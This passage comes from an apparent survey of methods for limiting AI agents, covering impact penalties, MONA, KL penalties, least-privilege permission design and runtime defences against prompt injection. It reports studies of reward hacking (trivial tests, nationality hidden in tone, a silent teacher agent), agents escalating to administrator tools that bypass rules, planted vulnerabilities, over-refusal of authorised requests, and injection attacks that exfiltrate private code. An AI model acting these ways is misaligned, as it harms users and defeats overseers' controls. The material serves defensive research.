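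The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. In these gridworlds the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can then earn nothing on any extra goal. Finishing therefore brings the full penalty, leaving a score of 1 − λ. That is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes. If λ is too small, the penalty no longer prevents the side effects. The penalty also treats harmful and wanted changes alike, and spending $30,000 of a firm's money changes what the firm can do in many ways.

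Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute. It compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states needs a trillion comparisons, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is intractable beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned estimate per extra goal, but it is hard to say what those estimates would be for an agent with a browser and an email account.

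*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the estimates with scores from other language models. Several overseers rate each proposed action and a cautious fallback, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of ratings. The penalty's weight adjusts automatically. With the settings for the coding test and a target of 5% harmful actions, it rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action, which holds the long-run rate of harmful actions at about one in 20.

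The results depended heavily on the task. In a text adventure game, the method cut ethical violations by a Claude agent from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate fixes for each of 300 software problems, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems but let a vulnerability through in 55.0%. With a 5% target, the rate of planted vulnerabilities fell to 5.0%, but the solve rate fell to 14.3%. That was only slightly better than always choosing the quickest fix, which by design never contained a planted vulnerability and solved 12.0%. The method also has to learn after each action whether that action did harm, and Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

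*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a more direct penalty on language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalising the harmful favours reduced harm among the risky ones from 43.9% to 24.1%, and reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Somebody had to specify the harm in advance, which general impact measures are meant to make unnecessary.

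### Short horizons

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent looks for reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected future reward. A fully short-sighted, or myopic, agent counts only the immediate reward. It has no reason to disable a monitor today so that it can cheat tomorrow, but it also has no reason to email a supplier for a bulk price, because the saving comes later. A deadline, by contrast, ends the agent's work at a set time but leaves it free to scheme until then.

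Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful foresight. Their training method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be later, but never for what actually happens later. The purchasing agent would be rewarded for emailing the supplier because its overseer can see the point of asking for a discount. If the early steps of a plan made no sense to the overseer, the agent would get no reward for them, however well the plan turned out.

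In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for code that failed on better tests. Training with MONA produced lower measured rewards but better code. In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than a Welsh one. These tasks had only two steps each, and the longer experiments used a gridworld, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

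The approval must be strictly separate from real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer. Using MONA also means giving up good plans that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, a Go move by the program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They say MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and advise trying better monitoring first.

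### Use in deployed systems

Quantilizers, general impact penalties and MONA appear to remain research methods, with no known use in a commercial agent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because the restriction weakens good planning along with bad. It is more hopeful about myopic training, and cites MONA as evidence.

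The closest widely used method to quantilization is a penalty in the training of language models. A developer starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, then trains it further on a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base. Drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the base model would rarely do. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models used this penalty. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), so a KL limit of 10 corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000.

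Cohen and colleagues showed how an agent can exploit such a budget. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral, which was good enough. With a budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and with a budget of 10 it often did the same. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you". The base model evidently gave silence a higher probability than it has among people. This is another case of the base distribution problem, because a model that imitates people cannot confidently rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and training can lead the agent to whatever behaviour the model fails to rule out.

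Other results suggest that the penalty is a weak safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that it does not fix heavy-tailed reward errors, in which a few outputs get enormously inflated scores. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the model can improve much only if the penalty is weak enough to permit large deviations. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that anchoring a model to its original base quickly made performance worse in a late phase of training, so the main experiments used the best model so far as the anchor. That may steady the training, but because the anchor moves with the model, it cannot hold the model to behaviour that people trusted at the start.

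Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several plausible models of human behaviour. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this for a large language model.

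## Deciding which permissions an agent receives

Most formal methods for limiting optimisation are still at the research stage, but organisations already use permissions, and a permission limit holds however hard the agent pursues its goal. Deciding which permissions to grant is harder for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its steps only after it has received access. An agent with narrow permissions gets stuck when the task unexpectedly requires others, but broad permissions include some the task turns out not to need, which an attacker could exploit or the agent could misuse by mistake.

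Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even without agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted lack of access to be the default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because a newly installed agent inherits its user's access to files, passwords and the network.

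A list of tools is only part of the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which least privilege applies, shown here for the office manager's purchasing agent:

| Level | What someone has to decide | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The ordering tool and a mailbox, but not the payroll system |
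| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No orders while the agent is still comparing prices |
| Argument | Which recipient, object or amount | Approved suppliers only, up to $30,000 |
| Data | How much a tool returns | A supplier's prices, without its bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A price-comparison agent can search but cannot order |

An administrator can decide in advance which tools an agent has. But whether the agent needs a tool at a given step depends on what has happened so far, so that decision requires checks while the agent runs. The next section covers these checks.

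### Choosing a plan that needs less

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They write the condition as:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

For a goal g, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that would achieve g to at least quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions currently granted. The agent should look for a plan that is good enough and needs only permissions in G.

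The paper's example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. One plan processes the records on the organisation's own machines, and the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Suppose the agent proposes the second plan and asks for permission to read the larger dataset, delete from it and send it out. Trimming unused permissions removes the permission to delete but leaves the other two, because the second plan needs them. The task itself doesn't need permission to read the larger dataset or send it out if the first plan produces an equally good report.

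A perfect trimming program could therefore return more intrusive permissions than necessary, and anyone who reviewed only the second plan would see nothing to cut. If no adequate plan fits within the permissions granted, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent propose a specific extension, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification.

Choosing permissions to fit a plan can be circular, because an agent may need access to find out which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited exploration first, since choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. Plans can also be hard to rank. One might read sensitive records locally, while another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company. Single permissions can be hard to rank too. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes two Microsoft permissions that are each sufficient for a job. Neither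 covers everything the other allows, and Microsoft's scale gives them the same privilege level. In such cases, somebody has to decide which risk matters more.

### Ways of setting the grant

In the most familiar method, an administrator writes the grant by hand. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. The advantage is that nothing a model outputs can change the administrator's settings. But a purchasing agent that renews software licences once a year then has access to the licensing account even while it buys laptops. Noyan proposes treating the role's permissions as an upper limit, granting only some of them for each task, and prohibiting certain combinations outright.

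Another method bases an agent's permissions on its task. Conseca, which Zhou and Zhang describe, derives its policies only from context that the designer has marked as trusted. For the laptop order, that could include the manager's request and the approved supplier list but exclude suppliers' emails and web pages. Text planted in an email therefore cannot widen the policy. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), authorises only operations that the user's task implies and asks the user about everything else. Vague requests are a problem for any system of this kind, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

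Language models can make mistakes when choosing an agent's permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not need.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes which permissions to grant an agent. Many online services publish a list of scopes, which are named bundles of operations that an outside application can request. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope counts the operations each scope permits and finds the set of scopes with the lowest total that covers every operation in the plan.

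Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately does not always give the narrowest permissions overall. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B. The narrowest scope for A permits five operations and the narrowest for B permits six, for a total of 11. If a third scope permits eight operations, including both A and B, it is the better choice. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which each scope is either selected or not.

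Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, with requests that a language model invented. When they asked other models to choose the scopes, the best commercial models of 2025 found the minimal set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. For tasks spanning several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices permitted 1.47 times as many operations as MiniScope's. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

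They also compared the permissions ChatGPT and Claude requested for users' accounts with those their connectors needed, and found six cases of excess permissions. The read-only functions advertised for ChatGPT's Gmail connector needed scopes covering 32 operations, but the connector requested scopes covering 50, including operations that could modify and delete email. The excess came from ordinary commercial defaults, not from an attacker or an unpredictable agent.

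MiniScope trims permissions to fit the agent's plan but doesn't look for a less intrusive plan. It catches some attacks. For example, if an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, the agent's new plan needs permission to delete, and the user sees an unexpected request. But an agent that already has permission to send email can send it to the wrong person without triggering a request.

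### Widening access in stages

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent permanently hold a small baseline of permissions and receive any others as leases that expire automatically. Holding a lease uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent's owner sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a change of policy, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling that excludes operations and combinations that are never acceptable.

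The price of a lease depends on how much power it grants and on the session's context. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The software multiplies a session's prices by 1.5 if the session has one of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, or a channel for changing or sending things outside. It multiplies them by 3 if the session has two. The ceiling forbids combining all three, so the software refuses any lease that would add the third.

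Suppose a coding agent needs to fix a fault in a public project after reading public comments, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the project opens an outside channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, requests write access, makes the fix in another six and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for asking twice. If it had taken both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

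These numbers come from a simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. Separate software would enforce the ceiling, the leases and the budget, so some of the protection would not depend on the agent's cooperation. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that limiting how long an agent holds access does not limit the harm, because a leak can take seconds. They also leave open whether an agent would respond to the prices.

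### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

An agent can often choose between several tools it has permission to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as healthcare, databases and education. Each task came with six tools, and any one of them could complete it. Three had ordinary powers, and the other three reached more data, made wider or more lasting changes, or bypassed safeguards. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call worked.

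In one task, the user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the normal enrolment tool and received a message to retry because the service was momentarily unreachable. The model switched to an administrator's tool that forced the entry through, bypassing the enrolment rules.

The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, 33.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures made these choices much more common. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after one failed attempt and in 35 after two.

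Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because the training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the requests in the tool-choice test were harmless. Training aimed directly at tool choice reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

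The main measure understates the problem, because it ignores an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a simple retry would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks and counted any use of a powerful tool. They also tested two kinds of help: a label on each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, and an instruction to follow least privilege and retry before escalating. The table shows some of their results as percentages of tasks:

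| Model | Powerful tool too early, no help | Any powerful tool, no help | Any powerful tool, labels and instruction | Completed with ordinary tools, no help | Completed with ordinary tools, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
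| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. They halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use, to 19.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 73.0% of tasks. Irrelevant labels of the same length, which gave each tool's response time, did not reduce any model's early use, so the content of the labels mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safest, partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. It completed only 19.9% of tasks without help.

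Both studies used simulated tools and only included tasks that a weaker tool could complete. Yang and colleagues also discarded cases where it was unclear which tool was more powerful, and real choices are often less clear. The models they tested are no longer the newest. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning*, it also found substantial over-privilege.

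None of these agents broke an access rule, because somebody had given them the powerful tools. If an ordinary tool is enough, the most reliable fix is to withhold the administrator's tool and tell the agent to retry.

### Identity, tokens and delegation

An agent can act under its user's identity or its own. If it uses the user's login, it can do everything the user can, and the service's records may not show which of them acted. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a least-privilege role can access or change sensitive data that its permissions were not meant to cover. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can give it less access than its user has and shut it off without locking the user out.

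An agent uses a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key, to prove what it is allowed to do. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without learning the password. Each token covers particular permissions, called scopes. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes an extension by South and colleagues that gives agents their own credentials, with precise limits that auditors can check. However, OAuth doesn't guarantee that applications request only the access they need. The same paper cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes.

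Tokens should also expire quickly. GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and work only for named projects, but even an hour can be longer than necessary. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs to change a time limit in one file and then make the matching change in a second. The agent should receive access to the second file when it reaches that step and lose it when the step ends. A fixed list of permitted files would give the agent access to that file for the whole task.

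Zhou and Zhang define a grant as part of the user's own authority, within limits the organisation sets. An agent should therefore never be able to do more than the person who authorised it, and a sub-agent should never be able to do more than the agent that called it. If a manager can spend $50,000, the agent might receive $30,000 of that and a sub-agent $5,000 to buy cables. Some access tokens use cryptography to enforce this. A holder can add restrictions before passing the token on, but nobody who receives it later can remove them.

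*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the rule to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any file or tool output, so planted text cannot influence it. When the main agent delegates work, it requests a grant for the sub-agent, and ordinary software filters that request.

Limiting each sub-agent's purchases does not by itself enforce a limit on their combined total. Suppose the purchasing agent calls two sub-agents and allows each to buy up to 20 laptops. Both can stay within their limits while the firm ends up with 40. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves part of the total before it buys. The software has to check what remains and reserve it in a single step, or both sub-agents could claim the last laptop.

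Restrictions can also disappear when software turns a policy into a token. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a token that grants general permission to send mail. Even though the mail service checks the token correctly, the assistant can still write to Bob. Either the token must specify the recipient, or a separate check must verify the recipient before the message is sent.

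### Confused deputies

Giving the agent its own identity creates a new way for people to exceed their authority. Suppose anyone in the firm can email the purchasing agent, and an intern with no spending authority asks it for a $2,000 camera. The ordering tool checks the agent's permission, which is valid, and places the order. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Prompt injection works in much the same way, except that the request comes from text on a supplier's web page instead of from an intern.

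The agent might notice that the intern has no right to ask. *SudoBench* (2026) tested this on ten models with pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and refused the other. Without information about who was allowed to do what, the two requests looked identical, and models passed an average of 4.9% of the confused-deputy pairs. When they were given the relevant permissions, the average rose to 51.8%.

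Many of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate work. In a related test with planted instructions, models given the source of each request passed 91.2% of the cases that required refusal and 58.0% of those that required action. Some refused because the data was sensitive, without accounting for whether the person had permission to use it.

An agent that passes only about half the pairs is far too unreliable to decide who may spend a firm's money. The ordering tool can do better if it receives the requester's identity along with the agent's and places an order only when both have permission. It would then reject the intern's camera order, however persuasive the email is. This rule depends on reliable identification, and it doesn't help when planted text redirects a request from someone who is authorized to spend.

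### Harmless permissions that combine

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a reported attack in which someone planted an instruction in a public GitHub project. A user's agent read it, collected the contents of the user's private projects and published them. Reading public comments, reading private code and posting publicly are each routine for a coding agent, but together they let a stranger steal the code. The agent had all three permissions because it used a common type of GitHub token that covered every project the user could reach. If the task was to summarise one project's open issues, the agent needed two read-only tools, but the token gave it about 40, including 16 that could write.

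The ceiling in the staged proposal targets this combination. In a simulation of the attack, the agent gains access to eight private projects, but the software blocks it from publishing. The software blocks it again after it has used up its budget and lost access to the projects, because it may still have their contents in its memory. The same rule would block a user who legitimately wants to move private code into a public project, so the user would need to approve an exception.

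When permissions are spread across different agents, checking each permission separately can miss risks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting what an agent could bring about through other agents as part of its own reach. For example, an agent might be unable to read payroll records but able to approve another agent's access to them. A list of the first agent's own data permissions may not show this influence over payroll.

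Parisel represents the organisation as a tree, with the company at the root, departments below it and individual resources at the ends. If the lowest point where two resources' branches meet is D levels below the root, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), times a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before the multiplier, two resources in different departments are 0.5 apart, while two that share only a department are 0.125 apart.

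One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. For a shared file, the strength of the influence is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read, multiplied by a sensitivity multiplier. Suppose a research agent saves supplier notes in a procurement folder, and a payment agent reads both that folder and the finance department's bank records. If the distance is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.35, the influence is 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675. If the organisation's threshold is 0.5, the research agent's reach includes everything the payment agent can do, including making payments. If the payment agent could read only procurement files, the influence would be about 0.17, below the threshold.

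The theory is presented without an experiment, and the threshold is a policy choice. The method also shows only that a route exists. The payment agent might treat the notes as harmless background and never act on them, so a low threshold could flag much ordinary cooperation. The method can show an organisation where to look before it deploys the agents. In this case, the organisation could store the notes where the payment agent cannot read them, or require a separate check before any payment based on them.

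## Enforcing permissions while the agent runs

A grant restricts an agent only if software checks each proposed action against the grant. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to order 12 laptops for $17,400. It sends the request to the ordering tool, which passes it to the ordering application. If the agent buys through a website instead, the browser sends a request to the seller's server. In both cases, a program runs on a computer and sends data over a network. Software can stop the order at any of these points, but the information available to it differs at each one.

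### Where software can check an action

| Point | Information available | What gets past a check there |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and inputs | Whatever the tool does beyond its description |
| Application | The orders, accounts or files that the call would affect | Actions in other applications |
| Browser request | The address and content of each request a page sends | Actions in desktop programs |
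| Operating system | Which programs run and which files they open | The business meaning of an action, such as whether a purchase is over budget |
| Network | The destination and the amount of data | Encrypted content, and misuse of a permitted service |

The tool call is the most convenient place for a check because the request has a fixed format with labelled inputs. Checks there work poorly for tools that accept almost anything. If the agent can run scripts, for example, the input is a whole program, and it is hard to tell what the program will do using a rule about names and inputs. Checks further along catch an effect whichever tool caused it, but they are harder to connect to the task. For example, "Spend at most $30,000" has to be translated into a rule about particular web requests.

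Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work at these later points. One, ceLLMate, intercepts a browser's web requests and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. AgentBound confines the programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Before allowing an operation, ZTAC identifies the exact object it would affect. At the moment of use, ZTAC checks that the operation reaches the same object, because a file name may by then point to a different file.

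A firm can enforce an agent's permissions at several points at once. A check on the ordering tool can compare each order's supplier and price with the permissions the agent was granted, while a network rule limits which servers the agent's computer can contact. The network rule could stop a script from sending the firm's files to an unknown server, even though it doesn't check orders.

### What AgentDojo measures

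Most of the evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Task Shield. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated environments, including Slack for messaging. Researchers pair each task with each attacker goal in the same environment. Fixed programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. This gives three figures: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

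The scoring can count failed attacks as successes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, recorded 160 successful attacks on an undefended agent but accepted only 152 after inspecting them. One of AgentDojo's checks, for example, counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden tool, even if the software blocks the request. The standard attacks are fixed in advance, so a low success rate is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who studies the defence first. Many of the published results use GPT-4o, and newer models may be better at resisting attacks and coping with restrictions.

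### Rules about tool calls: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a list of rules between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs. It also specifies what follows a blocked call: the software can end the run, ask the user or return an explanation to the agent. A rule for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
allow place_order
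when { supplier in ["Acme", "Northgate"]
       and quantity <= 20
       and total <= 30000 }
fallback: return "Outside the limits. Try an approved supplier."
```

The order for 12 laptops passes if it goes to Acme or Northgate. An order to any other seller matches no rule, so Progent blocks it by default. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, Progent blocks the call. The rule applies to each order separately, so two orders of $20,000 would both pass. Limiting their sum requires a budget, which the next section covers.

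Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates a risk that planted text will persuade the model to allow something harmful. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when:

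A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The software can apply a new policy without approval only if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. If the agent learns that only Acme stocks the right machine, the software can remove Northgate from the rule at once. Adding an unknown seller requires approval, whether a real shortage or planted text prompted the change. The solver cannot distinguish these two cases, so the protection depends on whoever approves the change.

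With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks with Progent as without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the AgentDojo rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

These main results come from runs in which the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore gave no protection against bad expansions, and the results mostly reflect how well the language model wrote the policies. With GPT-4o's first policy frozen, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. None succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but if they occurred independently, a task with ten updates would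 still have about a 46% chance of needing the reviewer's approval at least once.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updating step, which raised the success rate only slightly. Progent does not cover misleading text in the agent's answers or attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a supplier's page that persuades the agent to prefer an inferior laptop. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write.

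### Permissions for resources: AC4A

A Progent rule applies to one tool. If an agent can reach the manager's calendar both through a calendar tool and through a website, the firm has to restrict each route separately. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the resource instead. An application arranges its resources as a tree, and each permission combines a place in the tree with an action. This one covers reading every day in June:

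Year(2026)::Month(June), read

The application's developer supplies two functions. The first works out which permissions a call needs, and the second subtracts the permissions the agent already has. If the agent asks for events from 15 June to 15 July, its June permission covers only the June dates, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that permission for 1 to 15 July is missing. It also blocks an attempt to add an event on 29 June, because the agent has permission only to read.

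For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same resources and actions. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A covers any part it has no permission to use with a dark box. The agent might be able to read the June calendar but not use the "save" button. Parts not listed in the file stay available, which is the opposite of Progent's default. If a redesign changes a button so that it no longer matches the file, the restriction can disappear unnoticed.

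The function that translates calls can also be wrong. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar function that lists only January's events as needed when the call reads into mid-February. AC4A would let an agent with permission for January make the call. Numerical limits are also awkward in AC4A. To allow purchases under $200, a developer has to create a separate resource for them, whereas a Progent rule can compare the price directly.

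Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a simple game and a flight booking. They did not run a benchmark, so AC4A has no attack or completion rates to compare with Progent's. The booking gives some idea of the effort required of the user, who had to grant access to the June calendar, the flight listings, the booking of one particular flight and the credit card. A language model can grant missing permissions automatically, but Sharma and Grossman call that mode "not secure at all". Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so permission to change one appointment could later let the agent delete another on the same day.

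### Labels on data: CaMeL and Fides

Progent and AC4A can check what an order contains, but they do not track where its details came from. An order for 12 laptops looks the same to them whether the quantity came from the manager or from text planted on a web page. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent uses it.

CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the user wants an email comparing three suppliers' prices, the program might fetch three pages, have the quarantined model extract the prices, and email the result. Text planted in a page could falsify a price but could not add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the agent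 opened any page.

A third component, an interpreter, runs the program and records which sources each value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy. It could refuse, for instance, to email a confidential price list to someone who has no right to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues, however, object that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

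Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides, which lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. Fides labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When data is combined, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If purchasing and finance can read a contract, and finance and legal can read a forecast, only finance can read a summary of both.

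If these labels are applied simply, the software has to block any important action once the agent has read an untrusted email, because everything the agent writes afterwards might reflect that email. Fides avoids much of this blocking by storing untrusted results under names such as "email_1". The planning model can forward email_1 without reading it. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "does this email offer a discount?" Before a tool call, ordinary software can check that untrusted text did not influence the choice of action and that any data goes only to people allowed to read it.

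A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for planted instructions, but Zhou and Zhang point out that one word can still determine an important decision. If the question is whether the manager has approved an order, even a yes or no should not come from a supplier's email.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The completion figures below are for runs without attacks and give the four environments equal weight:

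| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The checks alone stop every attack but halve the agent's usefulness. Fides recovers part of the loss, and using a better model than GPT-4o recovers more, because GPT-4o often confused the stored names or failed to query the quarantined model. With o1, full protection still reduces completion by 23 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the gap narrows under attack because the ordinary agent's completion rate falls to 72%, while that of Fides with checks stays at 50%.

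Much of the remaining loss is intentional. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can know which actions to take. Many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. A rule against taking instructions from untrusted files blocks these tasks for the same reason it blocks an attack. A more capable model would not resolve the conflict, because somebody has to decide that the file is trustworthy. Progent may have lost so little usefulness on the same benchmark because its main test approved every expansion of permissions, including those based on text the agent had just read.

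The zero in the table depends on knowing in advance where attacks will appear. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo used it for at least one attack. A firm does not have that knowledge, so it would have to distrust more of its data and complete even fewer tasks, or risk trusting the wrong source. The zero also excludes attacks that the policy permits, such as adding a calendar entry with no guests or inserting a recommendation into the agent's answer.

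### Labels on whole tools: SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which takes a coarser approach. It labels whole tools, agents and databases, and records the paths that information takes between them. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that can make sensitive changes. Under that rule, the purchasing agent could not place an order after reading a supplier's web page unless the firm had marked its browsing tool as trusted. On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero.

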